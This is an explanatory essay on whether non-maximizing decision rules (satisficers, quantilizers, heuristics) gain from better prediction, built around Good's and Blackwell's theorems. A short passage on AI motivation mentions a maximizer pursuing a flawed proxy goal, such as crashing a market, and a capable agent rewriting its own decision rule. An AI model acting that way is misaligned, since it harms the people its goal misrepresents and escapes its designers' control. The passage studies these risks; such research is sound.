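# Can decision procedures that do not maximize make use of greater intelligence?

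## What it means for a decision procedure to use more intelligence

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, an animal, a machine) should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The standard answer is that the agent should be an expected-utility maximizer. Such an agent gives every possible consequence a number, called its utility. For each option, it averages the utilities of the possible consequences, weighting each by its probability, and it picks the option with the highest average. This rule goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, and in 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from a short list of axioms about preference.

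Many decision procedures are non-maximizing, meaning that at the moment of choice, nobody is looking for the option with the highest expected utility. For example, a driver takes the first parking space that is near enough, a doctor follows a short checklist, and a clerk applies a regulation whether or not the outcome looks good in that case.

It is not obvious whether decision procedures that do not maximize can make use of greater intelligence. A maximizer can use better predictions directly, because a better forecast can change which option it ranks highest. But a driver who takes the first parking space that is near enough may gain very little from a perfect map of every free space in town.

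### The predictor and the decision rule

We can divide an agent into a predictor, which forecasts what each option leads to, and a decision rule, which turns those forecasts into a choice. The same predictor can be used with very different rules. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025), a paper on forecasts that come with a guaranteed error rate, describes a range of rules for fields such as medicine and robotics. An agent could avoid risk by never acting, which amounts to ignoring the predictions. It could make full use of them by maximizing expected utility, accepting a real chance of a bad outcome in return for a high average. Or it could follow a more cautious rule between these two.

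A decision rule can fail to use much of what the predictor learns. *From substantive to procedural rationality*, by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, describes experiments in which people watch a random sequence of two symbols, 70% of one and 30% of the other, and earn a reward for guessing the next one. Always guessing the more common symbol would be right 70% of the time, but people almost never do that. They guess each symbol about as often as it occurs, so they are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Simon explains that they look for a pattern in the sequence, so part of the problem could be their predictor. But an agent that knew the exact frequencies, and knew there was no pattern, would still score 58% if its rule were to guess each symbol in proportion to its frequency.

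Maximizing is the easiest rule to write down. If an option has possible consequences x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and u(x) is the utility of consequence x, then

expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares two bets, each with a possible loss of €10 and a possible win of €20. The first has an even chance of each outcome, and the second has a two-in-three chance of losing. If utility is simply money, the first bet is worth €5 on average and the second is worth €0, so a maximizer takes the first.

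Simon introduced satisficing to economics in 1955. A satisficing agent searches through its options until it finds one that meets a target, called its aspiration level, and takes that option without comparing it with the others. In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) treat the aspiration level and the search as the two defining elements. They add that someone who finds nothing acceptable may lower the aspiration level and keep searching.

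A quantilizer, a more recent invention, starts from a trusted base distribution of actions, often the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The agent sorts these actions by expected utility and returns a random one from the top fraction q, as defined in *when to use quantilization*. With q = 0.1, it draws from the best tenth. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports her main guarantee that relying on a quantilizer does, on average, at most 1/q times as much harm as relying on the base distribution.

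A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that deliberately ignores part of the available information. In rule-following, the agent acts on a condition set in advance ("always keep a promise", "never exceed the dose on the label") and does not consider the forecast value of the outcome. These categories overlap a good deal in practice. According to Simon, expert chess players use heuristics to pick out a few lines of play, seldom as many as 100 branches, and then satisfice by stopping when a move looks good enough.

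### Three ways of getting smarter

"Greater intelligence" could mean several things, and they do not all help the same procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "economic man", the perfectly rational agent of textbook economics, as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the ability to solve the resulting optimization problem. Real agents fall short on each count, so greater intelligence could mean improving on any of them. An agent can search more widely and find more options, forecast consequences more accurately, or compute more efficiently, so that a given forecast or comparison takes less time, energy or money.

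The gain from computing with less effort is easy to overlook, because the classical theory assumes that thinking takes none. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, was uneasy about this. Someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Simon makes the same point with the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Checking every route would find the shortest, but the number of routes grows so quickly with the number of cities that no computer could finish the job for a large set.

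We can then test any procedure by holding its decision rule fixed, improving one of these three things, and seeing whether the results keep getting better, level off or get worse. If the procedure uses a target that changes, the method for changing it is part of the rule and also stays fixed.

The test is informative only if the decision rule stays fixed. Suppose an agent gets a better predictor and switches from satisficing to maximizing at the same time. It will probably do better, but we couldn't tell how much it would have improved under the old rule. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a fair comparison of systems that improve other systems needs common starting states, resources and evaluation conditions, since we can't tell which part of the process changed just from seeing a stronger agent at the end.

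If a procedure's results level off as its intelligence increases, it may have a ceiling, a level it cannot pass however good its predictions or wide its search. Results can also fall. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in one case, a sufficiently capable maximizer gets disastrous results because it pursues a proxy goal, a stated objective that only approximates what its designers want.

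### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to pick one of 100 options. Their true values follow a standard normal distribution, so the average option is worth 0, about two-thirds are worth between −1 and 1, and roughly one in 44 is worth more than 2. The agent sees only a forecast of each option's value. The correlation between forecasts and true values is r, which ranges from 0 for uninformative forecasts to 1 for perfect ones. Assume also that the forecasts are calibrated, so that options with a forecast of 1, for example, are worth 1 on average. Weaker forecasts then fall closer to 0. At r = 0.5, they are spread half as widely as the true values.

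Now give the same forecasts to four agents. The maximizer takes the option with the highest forecast. The satisficer goes down the list and accepts the first option with a forecast of 1 or more, or the best available if there is none. The quantilizer draws at random from the tenth of the options with the highest forecasts. The last agent follows a rule that ignores forecasts, such as "take whatever comes first on the list". On average they end up with options worth this much:

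| Decision rule | 100 options, r = 0.5 | 100 options, r = 1 | 10,000 options, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 1.25 | 2.51 | 3.85 |
| Satisficer, target 1 | 1.16 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Quantilizer, best tenth | 0.87 | 1.73 | 1.75 |
| Ignores forecasts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximizer's result is r times the expected largest value among n normal draws. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists that value as 2.5076 for 100 draws. A table in Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) supports this figure. It gives the expected gap between the largest and smallest of 100 draws as 5.015, and by symmetry the expected largest value is half of that. The quantilizer's result uses the average of the expected values for the ten highest ranks, calculated with the formula in Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). The satisficer's 1.53 is the average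 of all normal values above 1.

When forecasts are mediocre (r = 0.5), the satisficer gets 93% of what the maximizer gets, so the choice of rule hardly matters. With perfect forecasts it gets 61%, which falls to 40% when there are 10,000 options. On these assumptions, a satisficer with a fixed target falls further behind the maximizer as both get smarter.

Much of what the satisficer gains from better prediction is saved effort, which the table doesn't show. At r = 0.5, few forecasts reach 1, so it looks at about 40 of the 100 options before it stops. At r = 1, it looks at about six. Lengthening the list to 10,000 options doesn't help it, because it stops long before the 100th.

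The quantilizer's result doubles when r doubles, just as the maximizer's does, so it benefits proportionally from better forecasts until they are perfect. It cannot benefit from a wider search, because the top tenth of a normal distribution averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean however many options the pool contains.

Even a maximizer improves slowly as it searches more options. Gwern gives √(2 ln n) as an upper bound on the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, and this bound grows very slowly. Going from 100 options to 10,000 adds 1.34 to the expected maximum, and going on to a million would add about 1 more. The expected maximum keeps growing with sample size when the distribution has no upper bound, as with the normal, according to teaching material from San José State University. If option values ran only from 0 to 1, the maximizer would level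 off too, but only because it would already be getting nearly the highest possible value, not because of a limit in the procedure itself.

Modeling more efficient computation requires one more assumption, a deduction for each option examined. Suppose forecasts are perfect, there are 100 options, and each examination subtracts 0.02 from the value of the final choice. A maximizer that examines every option loses 2 and is left with about 0.51, while the satisficer loses about 0.13 and keeps 1.40. If the deduction falls to 0.001, the maximizer ends up with 2.41 and the satisficer with 1.52. The two do equally well when the deduction is roughly 0.01. The comparison is somewhat unfair to maximizing, because a shrewder maximizer would account for the deduction and stop early. Still, it shows that when thinking takes fewer resources, the benefit goes mostly to the agent that does a lot of it.

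The rest of the set-up favors the maximizer. The agent knows all its options, and its forecasts have no systematic error and concern exactly what counts as success. Artinger and colleagues would class this as a problem of risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, and they agree that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing there. Their case for satisficing rests on two kinds of problem that the table doesn't cover: situations of uncertainty, where nobody can list all the possible outcomes in advance, and problems too large for anyone to compute the best answer.

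### Why the procedure matters and the behavior does not settle it

We have to look at what goes on inside an agent, and not only at its choices, to tell whether it benefits from intelligence, because an observer can describe any behavior as maximizing some utility function. Milton Friedman argued, roughly, that an economic model may treat people as if they maximized, whatever happens in their heads, so long as it predicts well. That can be a sensible policy for an economist who wants to forecast prices, but it does not distinguish agents that maximize from agents that do not.

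Any agent can be described as perfectly maximizing some utility function. Given a list of what the agent would do in every possible situation, we can define a utility function that gives 1 whenever the agent does exactly that and 0 whenever it does anything else. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay by Katja Grace, recounts this argument as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has used it. His example is a creature that only twitches, which maximizes a utility function that rewards just those twitches.

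The satisficer in the table gets a perfect score from its tailor-made utility function at both r = 0.5 and r = 1, so the score doesn't reflect the improvement in its results from 1.16 to 1.53. Similarly, if an agent always picks the option with the lowest forecast, better forecasts lower its results from −1.25 to −2.51, yet an observer could still call it a perfect maximizer of minus the value. The test therefore needs a scale for results that is chosen independently of the agent's behavior, before anyone observes it. Calling an agent a maximizer must also be a claim about how it computes its choices, because otherwise the term would apply to every agent.

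Simon made much the same distinction in the 1970s. In his terms, behavior is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals under the given conditions. To find the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements, for example, one needs to know the requirements and the prices, but nothing about the shopper. Whether behavior is procedurally rational depends on the deliberation that produced it. Economists had mostly studied substantive rationality and psychologists procedural rationality, which he thought explained why they talked to each other so little.

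The distinction matters in practice because two procedures can make the same choice now and different choices later. When exactly one option on a list has a forecast of 1 or more, the maximizer and the satisficer both pick it, so an observer could not tell them apart. On a longer list, their choices can differ.

### Who disagrees, and how AI came into it

Economists and psychologists disagree about how to regard people who do not maximize. Artinger and colleagues complain that the appeal of utility maximization has led many to dismiss satisficing as "an undesirable quirk of human behavior". They belong to the school of ecological rationality, which holds that a procedure is rational if it succeeds in the environment where it is used. Others keep the optimizing standard but apply it to the agent's program instead of its individual decisions. On this view, called bounded optimality, an agent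 does as well as one can ask if it has the best program its hardware can run, and that program may well do no maximizing.

The question also arose separately in agent foundations, a field that studies idealized agents mathematically in the hope of understanding AI systems more capable than people. The field has commonly modeled these agents as expected-utility maximizers. When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it warned that a utility function may leave out something the agent's operators care about. For example, a maximizer told to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash in the process. The more capable the agent, the more strange and damaging shortcuts it can take.

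That gave researchers a motive to look for agents that stop short of maximizing, but whatever keeps an agent from pursuing a flawed goal to the limit will also keep it from pursuing a sound one that far. MIRI acknowledged that agents that look for good strategies rather than the very best seemed likely to end up "reducing both the benefits and the risks" of AI that surpasses humans. How much benefit remains depends on where the ceiling lies, which in the normal example depended on details such as the choice of q or the height of the target.

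It is also unclear whether such an agent would keep its decision rule. In the AI Impacts essay, Grace accepts that any behavior fits some utility function but argues that coherence considerations still push agents toward pursuing goals. If that is right, holding the decision rule fixed is a fair way to measure a procedure, but a very capable agent might change its own rule.

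## The case that only maximizers always gain from better information

An expected-utility maximizer never expects to do worse by looking at free information before it chooses. The British statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. In 1988 the Dutch decision theorist Peter Wakker argued for something close to the converse, that agents who rank risky options differently will sometimes turn down free information. If both are right, only maximizers can count on better prediction to help them.

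Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question of why anyone should collect more evidence instead of judging by what they already have. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher, had made much the same argument in 1931, and that Frank Ramsey had also made it before Good, in a note he never published.

### Good's theorem

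Suppose an agent can take or refuse a bet that pays +10 or −10 at even odds, and its utility equals the payoff. Taking the bet is worth 0 on average, the same as refusing. Now suppose the agent can first run a free test that predicts the outcome correctly 80% of the time. If the test predicts a win, the bet is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average, so the agent takes it. If the test predicts a loss, the bet is worth −6 on average, so the agent refuses.

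| | Test predicts a win | Test predicts a loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Without the test, the agent has to pick one row and gets that row's average, which is 0 for either row. With the test, it can pick the better row in each column, which is worth 3 on average. The same calculation gives 4 for a test that is right 90% of the time and 5 for one that is always right.

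The general proof follows the table. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, set it out roughly as follows. Write a for an option, h for a possible state of the world and e for a possible result of the test. Let

f(a, e) = P(e) × Σₕ P(h | e) u(a, h),

which is the part of option a's expected utility that comes from the cases where the result is e.

1. Without the test, the agent must choose one option for all results. The expected utility of a is Σₑ f(a, e). Call the option with the highest total a*. The agent takes it and expects Σₑ f(a*, e).
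2. With the test, the agent sees e, updates its probabilities and takes whichever option is best given e. Before the test, it therefore expects Σₑ maxₐ f(a, e).
3. For each result e, maxₐ f(a, e) is at least f(a*, e), because a* is still among the options.
4. Adding up over all the results, the total with the test is at least the total without it.

The gain is strictly positive if some result that could really occur would make a* no longer the best choice, and zero otherwise. Suppose the bet pays +10 or −1 instead. Its expected value is 4.5 without a test. The bet is still worth taking after an 80% test predicts a loss (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2), so the test adds nothing. Even a 90% test adds nothing. With a 95% test, the agent refuses the bet after a predicted loss, and the expected value rises to about 4.73. So even a maximizer can gain nothing from better prediction over a wide range of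 accuracy.

The theorem is also only about averages. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives a case in which true information leads to a worse result. The weather is sunny, windy or rainy, with equal probability. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so you stay in. Then you learn that it isn't raining. Going out now averages 10, so you go, but it's windy and you get 6 instead of 8. Before you find out whether it's raining, though, you can expect an average of 9.33, because two-thirds of the time you'll go out and average 10, and the rest of the time you'll stay in and get 8.

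### When one source is better than another

Good compared some information with none, but to define a *better* predictor we need to compare two sources of information. The statistician David Blackwell worked out how in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He built on a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, who counted one experiment as more informative than another if anything we can achieve using the second, we can also achieve using the first.

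Blackwell's theorem connects this to a simple idea called garbling. A source B is a garbling of a source A if you can reproduce B by taking A's signals and adding random noise, where the noise doesn't depend on the true state. In symbols, there are probabilities g(b | a) such that, for every state h,

P(b | h) = Σₐ g(b | a) P(a | h),

where a and b now stand for signals from A and B. The theorem is that A is worth at least as much as B to every expected-utility maximizer, in every decision problem, if and only if B is a garbling of A.

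For example, the 80% test is a garbling of the 90% test. If you reverse the 90% test's prediction at random one time in eight, the result is right with probability 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. One direction of the theorem is therefore easy to see, since anyone who has the 90% test could turn it into the 80% test and so can't be worse off. The other direction, which is harder to show, is that if B is not a garbling of A, a maximizer would do better with B in some decision.

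For many pairs of information sources, neither is better for every maximizer. Suppose test X always recognizes a coming win, but also predicts a win for half of the losses. Test Y always recognizes a coming loss, but also predicts a loss for half of the wins. For an optional bet that pays +10 or −1 at even odds, X raises the expected value from 4.5 to 4.75 and Y adds nothing. If the bet instead pays +1 or −10, Y raises the expected value from 0 to 0.25 and X adds nothing.

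This limits what the theorem implies about greater intelligence. A new predictor may be more accurate overall without being better in Blackwell's sense, for instance if it is worse at recognizing a few rare states. A maximizer that replaces its old predictor with the new one may do worse in decisions that depend on those states. If it keeps the old predictor and adds the new one, it can't expect to do worse.

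### Agents that would pay not to know

Wakker's argument concerns independence, one of the standard axioms behind expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers lottery B to lottery A, where a lottery is a gamble with known probabilities. The agent can then choose between two options that depend on the roll of a die. If the die comes up six, the first option gives it B and the second gives it A. Otherwise, both give it a third lottery, C. Independence requires the agent to prefer the first option, because the two differ only when the die comes up six, and in that case it prefers B.

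Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, considers an agent that violates independence. It prefers B to A, but it also prefers a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C. The agent gets its choice of A or B if a die shows six, and C otherwise. It can look at the die for free before choosing. If it looks and sees a six, it will choose B, so looking amounts to choosing the mixture of B and C. If it doesn't look, it will choose the mixture of A and C, which it likes better. It therefore refuses to look, and it would even give up a small amount to avoid looking.

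Wakker assumes that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and that they have no sudden jumps. Any such agent that also satisfies independence is an expected-utility maximizer. Hence, among agents that meet these assumptions, only maximizers never turn down free information. The result does not apply to procedures that don't rank lotteries at all. For instance, an agent that always takes the first option on a list has no reason to avoid information, because it never uses any.

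The violation is not an exotic one. The French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people make it, and Pettigrew tells it with 100 lottery tickets, of which you hold one:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| First choice, risky | £1m | £0 | £5m |
| Second choice, safe | £0 | £1m | £1m |
| Second choice, risky | £0 | £0 | £5m |

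Many people choose the safe option in the first problem and the risky option in the second. Suppose they could find out beforehand whether their ticket is between 1 and 89. If it is, both options pay the same. If it isn't, both problems become the same choice between £1m for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of £5m. Whichever they would then pick conflicts with their original choice in one of the problems, and in that problem they would rather not find out.

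The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory, risk-weighted expected utility, on which such preferences are rational. As Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, describes it, the theory takes account of the probability of an outcome and also of the probability of getting something strictly better. The agent starts from the worst outcome, u₁, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much:

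value = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

With r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. With r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because it discounts improvements that aren't certain. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, works through a case with this cautious agent and two lotteries:

| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/2) |
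|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

Before learning anything, the agent values lottery 1 at (1/2)² + (1/6)² ≈ 0.28 and lottery 2 at −1 + 1 × (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.14, so it would take lottery 1. Now it can find out for free whether state 3 holds. If state 3 holds, both lotteries pay 0. If not, the agent values lottery 1 at about 1.11 and lottery 2 at about 1.22, and it switches to lottery 2. Finding out therefore amounts to taking lottery 2, which the agent now values at half as much as lottery 1, so it prefers not to find out.

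Buchak accepts this consequence. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she argues that it is rational not to look for more evidence when the possible gains don't make up for the risk that the evidence will mislead. Wakker draws the opposite lesson, because he thinks free information should be welcome under any good theory of rational choice.

Whether the information harms this agent depends on how we measure results. By its own risk-weighted standard, its prospects fall from 0.28 to 0.14. By the plain average, lottery 1 is worth 0.67 and lottery 2 is worth 1.17, so the information raises its average payoff by 0.5. Someone who cared only about how much such agents earn over many decisions would want to force the information on them.

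### Judging by the worst case

The harm is harder to explain away for agents that don't have a single probability for each event. If you know nothing about how a coin is weighted, you might think it more honest to allow every probability of heads from 0 to 1 than to settle on 0.5. One rule for such agents, called gamma-maximin, is to work out the expected utility of each option under every probability in the range and take the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

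Suppose the agent can bet on a fair coin that pays +2 for heads and −1 for tails. The agent's probabilities all give heads a 0.5 chance, so they agree that the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the agent would take it.

Before it decides, someone tosses the fair coin and also a second coin, which lands heads with unknown probability b. The agent can learn, for free, whether the two coins matched. The probability of a match is 0.5 × b + 0.5 × (1 − b) = 0.5, whatever b is. If they matched, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is

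0.5b / 0.5 = b,

and if they didn't match, it is 1 − b. But b could be anything from 0 to 1. So whichever answer the agent gets, its probability for heads spreads from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this dilation.

After a match, the bet is worth 2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1, which runs from −1 to 2. The agent refuses because the lowest value, −1, is worse than the 0 it gets by refusing. After a mismatch it refuses for the same reason. It can foresee that looking guarantees 0, while not looking leaves it with a bet worth 0.5, so it would pay anything up to 0.5 to avoid the information.

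Bradley and Steele discuss a similar case with urns and marbles, and remark that any sensible person offered unhelpful free evidence would ignore it rather than pay to avoid it. A maximizer can ignore it, because if it treats b as 0.5 on average, it learns nothing about the fair coin from the match and takes the bet as before. The worst-case agent can't ignore the evidence, because its rule makes it respond to its new uncertainty.

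### Sticking to a plan

The agents in these examples would all avoid the loss if they could decide what to do in advance and then do it. In the two-coin case, there are four possible plans:

| Plan | Value, depending on b | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Bet whatever the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 |
| Bet only after a match | 0.5 × (3b − 1) | −0.5 |
| Bet only after a mismatch | 0.5 × (2 − 3b) | −0.5 |

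By its own worst-case rule, the agent's best plan is to bet whatever the answer is. If it sticks to this plan, looking doesn't leave it worse off. Likewise, Buchak's agent can plan to take lottery 1 even if it learns that state 3 doesn't hold, and then its prospects stay at 0.28.

Ye turns this into a general principle. Better information keeps all the old plans available and adds new ones. With a 90% reliable weather forecast, you can arrange to carry an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and only 10% of dry ones. You can't do that with an 80% forecast, but the 90% forecast lets you arrange anything the 80% one does. An agent that chooses the best plan in advance, and is certain to follow it, can only benefit from having more plans. This holds for most alternatives to expected utility. Ye requires only that adding options to a list never turns an unacceptable option into an acceptable one, and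 names regret theory, in which the agent minds how its choice compares with the ones it passed up, as an exception. *Informativeness of Experiments for min max and max min Decision Rules* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion, extending Blackwell's theorem to rules that judge by the worst case.

But the agent may no longer want to follow its plan when the time comes. In the two-coin case, following the plan means taking a bet that, by the agent's own rule, now looks worse than refusing. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should do this. Those who favor "resolute" choice think there is something inconsistent about judging a plan best and then abandoning it when nothing unexpected has happened. Their opponents favor "sophisticated" choice, in which the agent predicts what it will want later and plans around it. Bradley and Steele illustrate this with Odysseus, who knows that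 the sirens' song will make him want to jump overboard, so he has his crew tie him to the mast.

Wakker had considered this objection. He conceded that his agent might like to fix its later choice in advance, but assumed that it could not. Whether an agent can do so depends on its situation. Some agents can sign a contract, leave instructions, or use a device that carries out the plan without asking again. So Wakker's argument rules out only the combination of violating independence and choosing afresh each time new information arrives.

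Bradley and Steele offer a different response for agents with a range of probabilities. On their preferred rule, an agent rejects an option only if some other option beats it on every probability in the range. In the two-coin case, after the agent looks, neither betting nor refusing beats the other on every probability, so it may do either, and it can't say beforehand which it will do. Suppose b is really 1, so that a match means heads. Then looking could be worth as much as 1, if the agent bets only after a match, or as little as −0.5, if it bets only after a mismatch. Not looking is worth 0.5, between those two values, so the agent may look or not look.

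They prove that this generalizes. For any single probability in the agent's range, the agent may respond to each possible result with the choice that is best given that probability and the result. By Good's theorem, looking and then choosing this way is worth at least as much, on that probability, as not looking. So not looking can never beat looking, and the agent may always look.

This guarantee is weaker than a maximizer's. The rule still permits the agent to pay to avoid free evidence, or to look at the evidence and then turn down a good bet. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can do better, but they think the case for imprecise probabilities is strong enough to accept the weaker guarantee. Some authors would instead take this as a reason to give up imprecise probabilities.

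### What Good's theorem takes for granted

Maximizers can also lose from information when the theorem's assumptions fail. The most obvious assumption is that the information is free. If looking takes money, time or mental effort, Pettigrew subtracts the value of those from the value of looking to see whether there is a net gain. Being told who the murderer is before you read a detective novel takes none of these, but it makes the novel less fun. Bradley and Steele don't count this as free information, because it changes what the options are worth.

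The theorem also measures the gain by the agent's own probabilities. In the earlier bet, which pays +10 or −10, an agent that believes its test is right 80% of the time expects to gain 3 from using it. If the test is really right only 40% of the time, the agent still takes the bet after each predicted win, but it wins only 40% of those bets and loses 1 on average over all cases, compared with 0 without the test. A maximizer always *expects* to gain from free information, but it can count on actually gaining only if it is right about how reliable the information is.

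The agent also has to update correctly. Good assumed that whatever the agent learns is true and that the possible pieces of evidence don't overlap, so the agent learns exactly one of them and knows which. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to evidence that leaves the agent uncertain about what it has observed, provided it updates by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule. But overlapping evidence can be a serious problem. Pettigrew describes a simplified version of a case by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which a hand points to one of four numbered positions around a dial. A quick look tells the agent only that the hand is at its true position or one of the two next to it. The agent can bet on odd or on even, winning 4 if right and losing 6 if wrong, or refuse to bet.

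Before looking, each bet is worth −1 on average, so the agent refuses and gets 0. If it looks when the hand is at position 1, it learns that the hand is at 4, 1 or 2. Two of these are even, so it bets on even and loses 6. The same happens at each of the other positions, so looking guarantees a loss of 6, even though everything the agent learned was true. The agent could avoid this loss if it knew exactly what it had learned, because only a hand at 1 produces the evidence "4, 1 or 2". The case assumes that the agent can't identify its own evidence that precisely. Again, deciding in advance not to bet would prevent the loss, so planning ahead can protect maximizers as well.

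Good also assumed that nobody else reacts to what the agent knows. Suppose a bookmaker offers the fair-coin bet, worth 0.5, as a promotion, but withdraws it from anyone who has seen the coin. A free look then reduces the value from 0.5 to 0. Such reactions are common in bargaining and competition, where being better informed can make others less willing to deal with you.

Finally, the gain is measured by the agent's own utility function. If that function leaves out something that matters to the people the agent works for, the theorem does not guarantee that better information will help them.

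### Harm along the way and ceilings

An agent that loses from one piece of information can still gain from more of it, so these results don't directly show whether a procedure has a ceiling. In *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, Schlee answered Wakker with a proof about agents that violate independence but satisfy a weak dominance condition (roughly, they don't prefer an option that is worse however things turn out). Perfect information never has negative value for these agents, so only partial information can harm them.

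The two examples above fit this pattern. "Partial" here means learning whether the coins matched, or whether state 3 holds, and "full" means learning how the fair coin landed, or which of the three states holds:

| Agent and problem | None | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer, coin bet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Worst-case agent, coin bet | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximizer, two lotteries | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.67 |
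| Risk-weighted agent, two lotteries, plain average | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.67 |
| Risk-weighted agent, two lotteries, own standard | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.72 |

With full information, the worst-case agent bets exactly when the coin landed heads, just as the maximizer does. The risk-weighted agent also makes the maximizer's choice in every state, because there is no risk left for either agent to treat differently. Partial information can leave these agents worse off, but with full information they do as well as the maximizer.

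By contrast, in the earlier example with 100 options, better forecasts always helped the satisficer with a fixed target, but even perfect ones left it well short of the maximizer. Schlee's condition fails here because the satisficer will take an option that meets its target even when it could find one on the same list that is certainly worth more.

Another reason Good's theorem can't settle where ceilings lie is that it keeps the list of options fixed, whereas wider search adds options. A maximizer with accurate forecasts can't expect to lose from a longer list, since it can ignore the additions, but that argument is separate from Good's theorem and requires the forecasts for the new options to be as good as those for the old ones. To find a procedure's ceiling, we have to determine what it would choose if it knew exactly what every option leads to, and whether a longer list would change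 that choice.

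## The case for simple heuristics that ignore information

By Good's theorem, a maximizer never expects to lose by taking free evidence into account. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin argue that people often judge better when they ignore some of the evidence, even if using it would take no effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) make this case in *Homo Heuristicus* and count Good among those who hold the opposite view.

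The two positions can be reconciled. Good's agent already has its probabilities and only needs to update them. Real agents have to estimate theirs from a limited number of past cases, and estimating more things from the same cases can make their predictions worse.

The usual defense of heuristics is that they save effort in exchange for some accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton accept that this trade-off occurs, but they claim that there are sometimes also less-is-more effects, where using more than a certain amount of information or computation makes an agent less accurate.

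The central idea of ecological rationality is that whether a heuristic works depends on where someone uses it. For example, a baseball player can catch a high ball by running at whatever speed keeps the angle of gaze constant, without estimating the ball's speed, its spin, or the wind. This rule fails if the ball has just left the bat, and the player then needs a slightly different one. Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, describe the mind as having an "adaptive toolbox" of such rules, each suited to certain environments.

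### Take-the-best

The heuristic that these researchers have studied most is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996. It is a way of judging which of two things scores higher on something you can't observe yet, using simple cues that favor one side, the other or neither. It has three steps:

1. Look up the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue that favors one side.
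3. Choose that side, and ignore the remaining cues.

A cue's validity is the share of past comparisons it got right, leaving out those where it favored neither side. Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, give a small example with three cues and five comparisons. Here it is with the comparisons as football matches:

| Match | Last result favors | League position favors | Recent goals favor | Winner |
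|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team B | Team B | Neither | Team B |
| 2 | Team B | Team A | Team A | Team B |
| 3 | Team B | Neither | Neither | Team A |
| 4 | Team A | Team A | Team A | Team A |
| 5 | Team A | Team A | Team B | Team A |

The last result was right in four matches out of five, so its validity is 0.8. League position was right in three out of four (0.75), and recent goals in one out of three (0.33).

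Suppose Germany plays England. Both won their last match, Germany is higher in the league, and England has scored more goals lately. You check the last result first, and it favors neither team. You check league position next, and it favors Germany, so you predict a German win without looking at goals.

Multiple regression, a standard statistical method for such problems, would give each of the three cues a weight. It estimates the weights together to allow for overlap between cues (a team high in the league has usually scored a lot of goals). Another heuristic, tallying, counts how many cues favor each side and treats them as equally important. Here one cue favors each side, so you would have to guess.

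Take-the-best is part of an agent's predictor. A maximizer could use it to forecast the winner and then place the bet with the highest expected utility, so the success of take-the-best is not by itself evidence against maximizing. It does suggest that a predictor may do better by using less information.

### Tests against more complex methods

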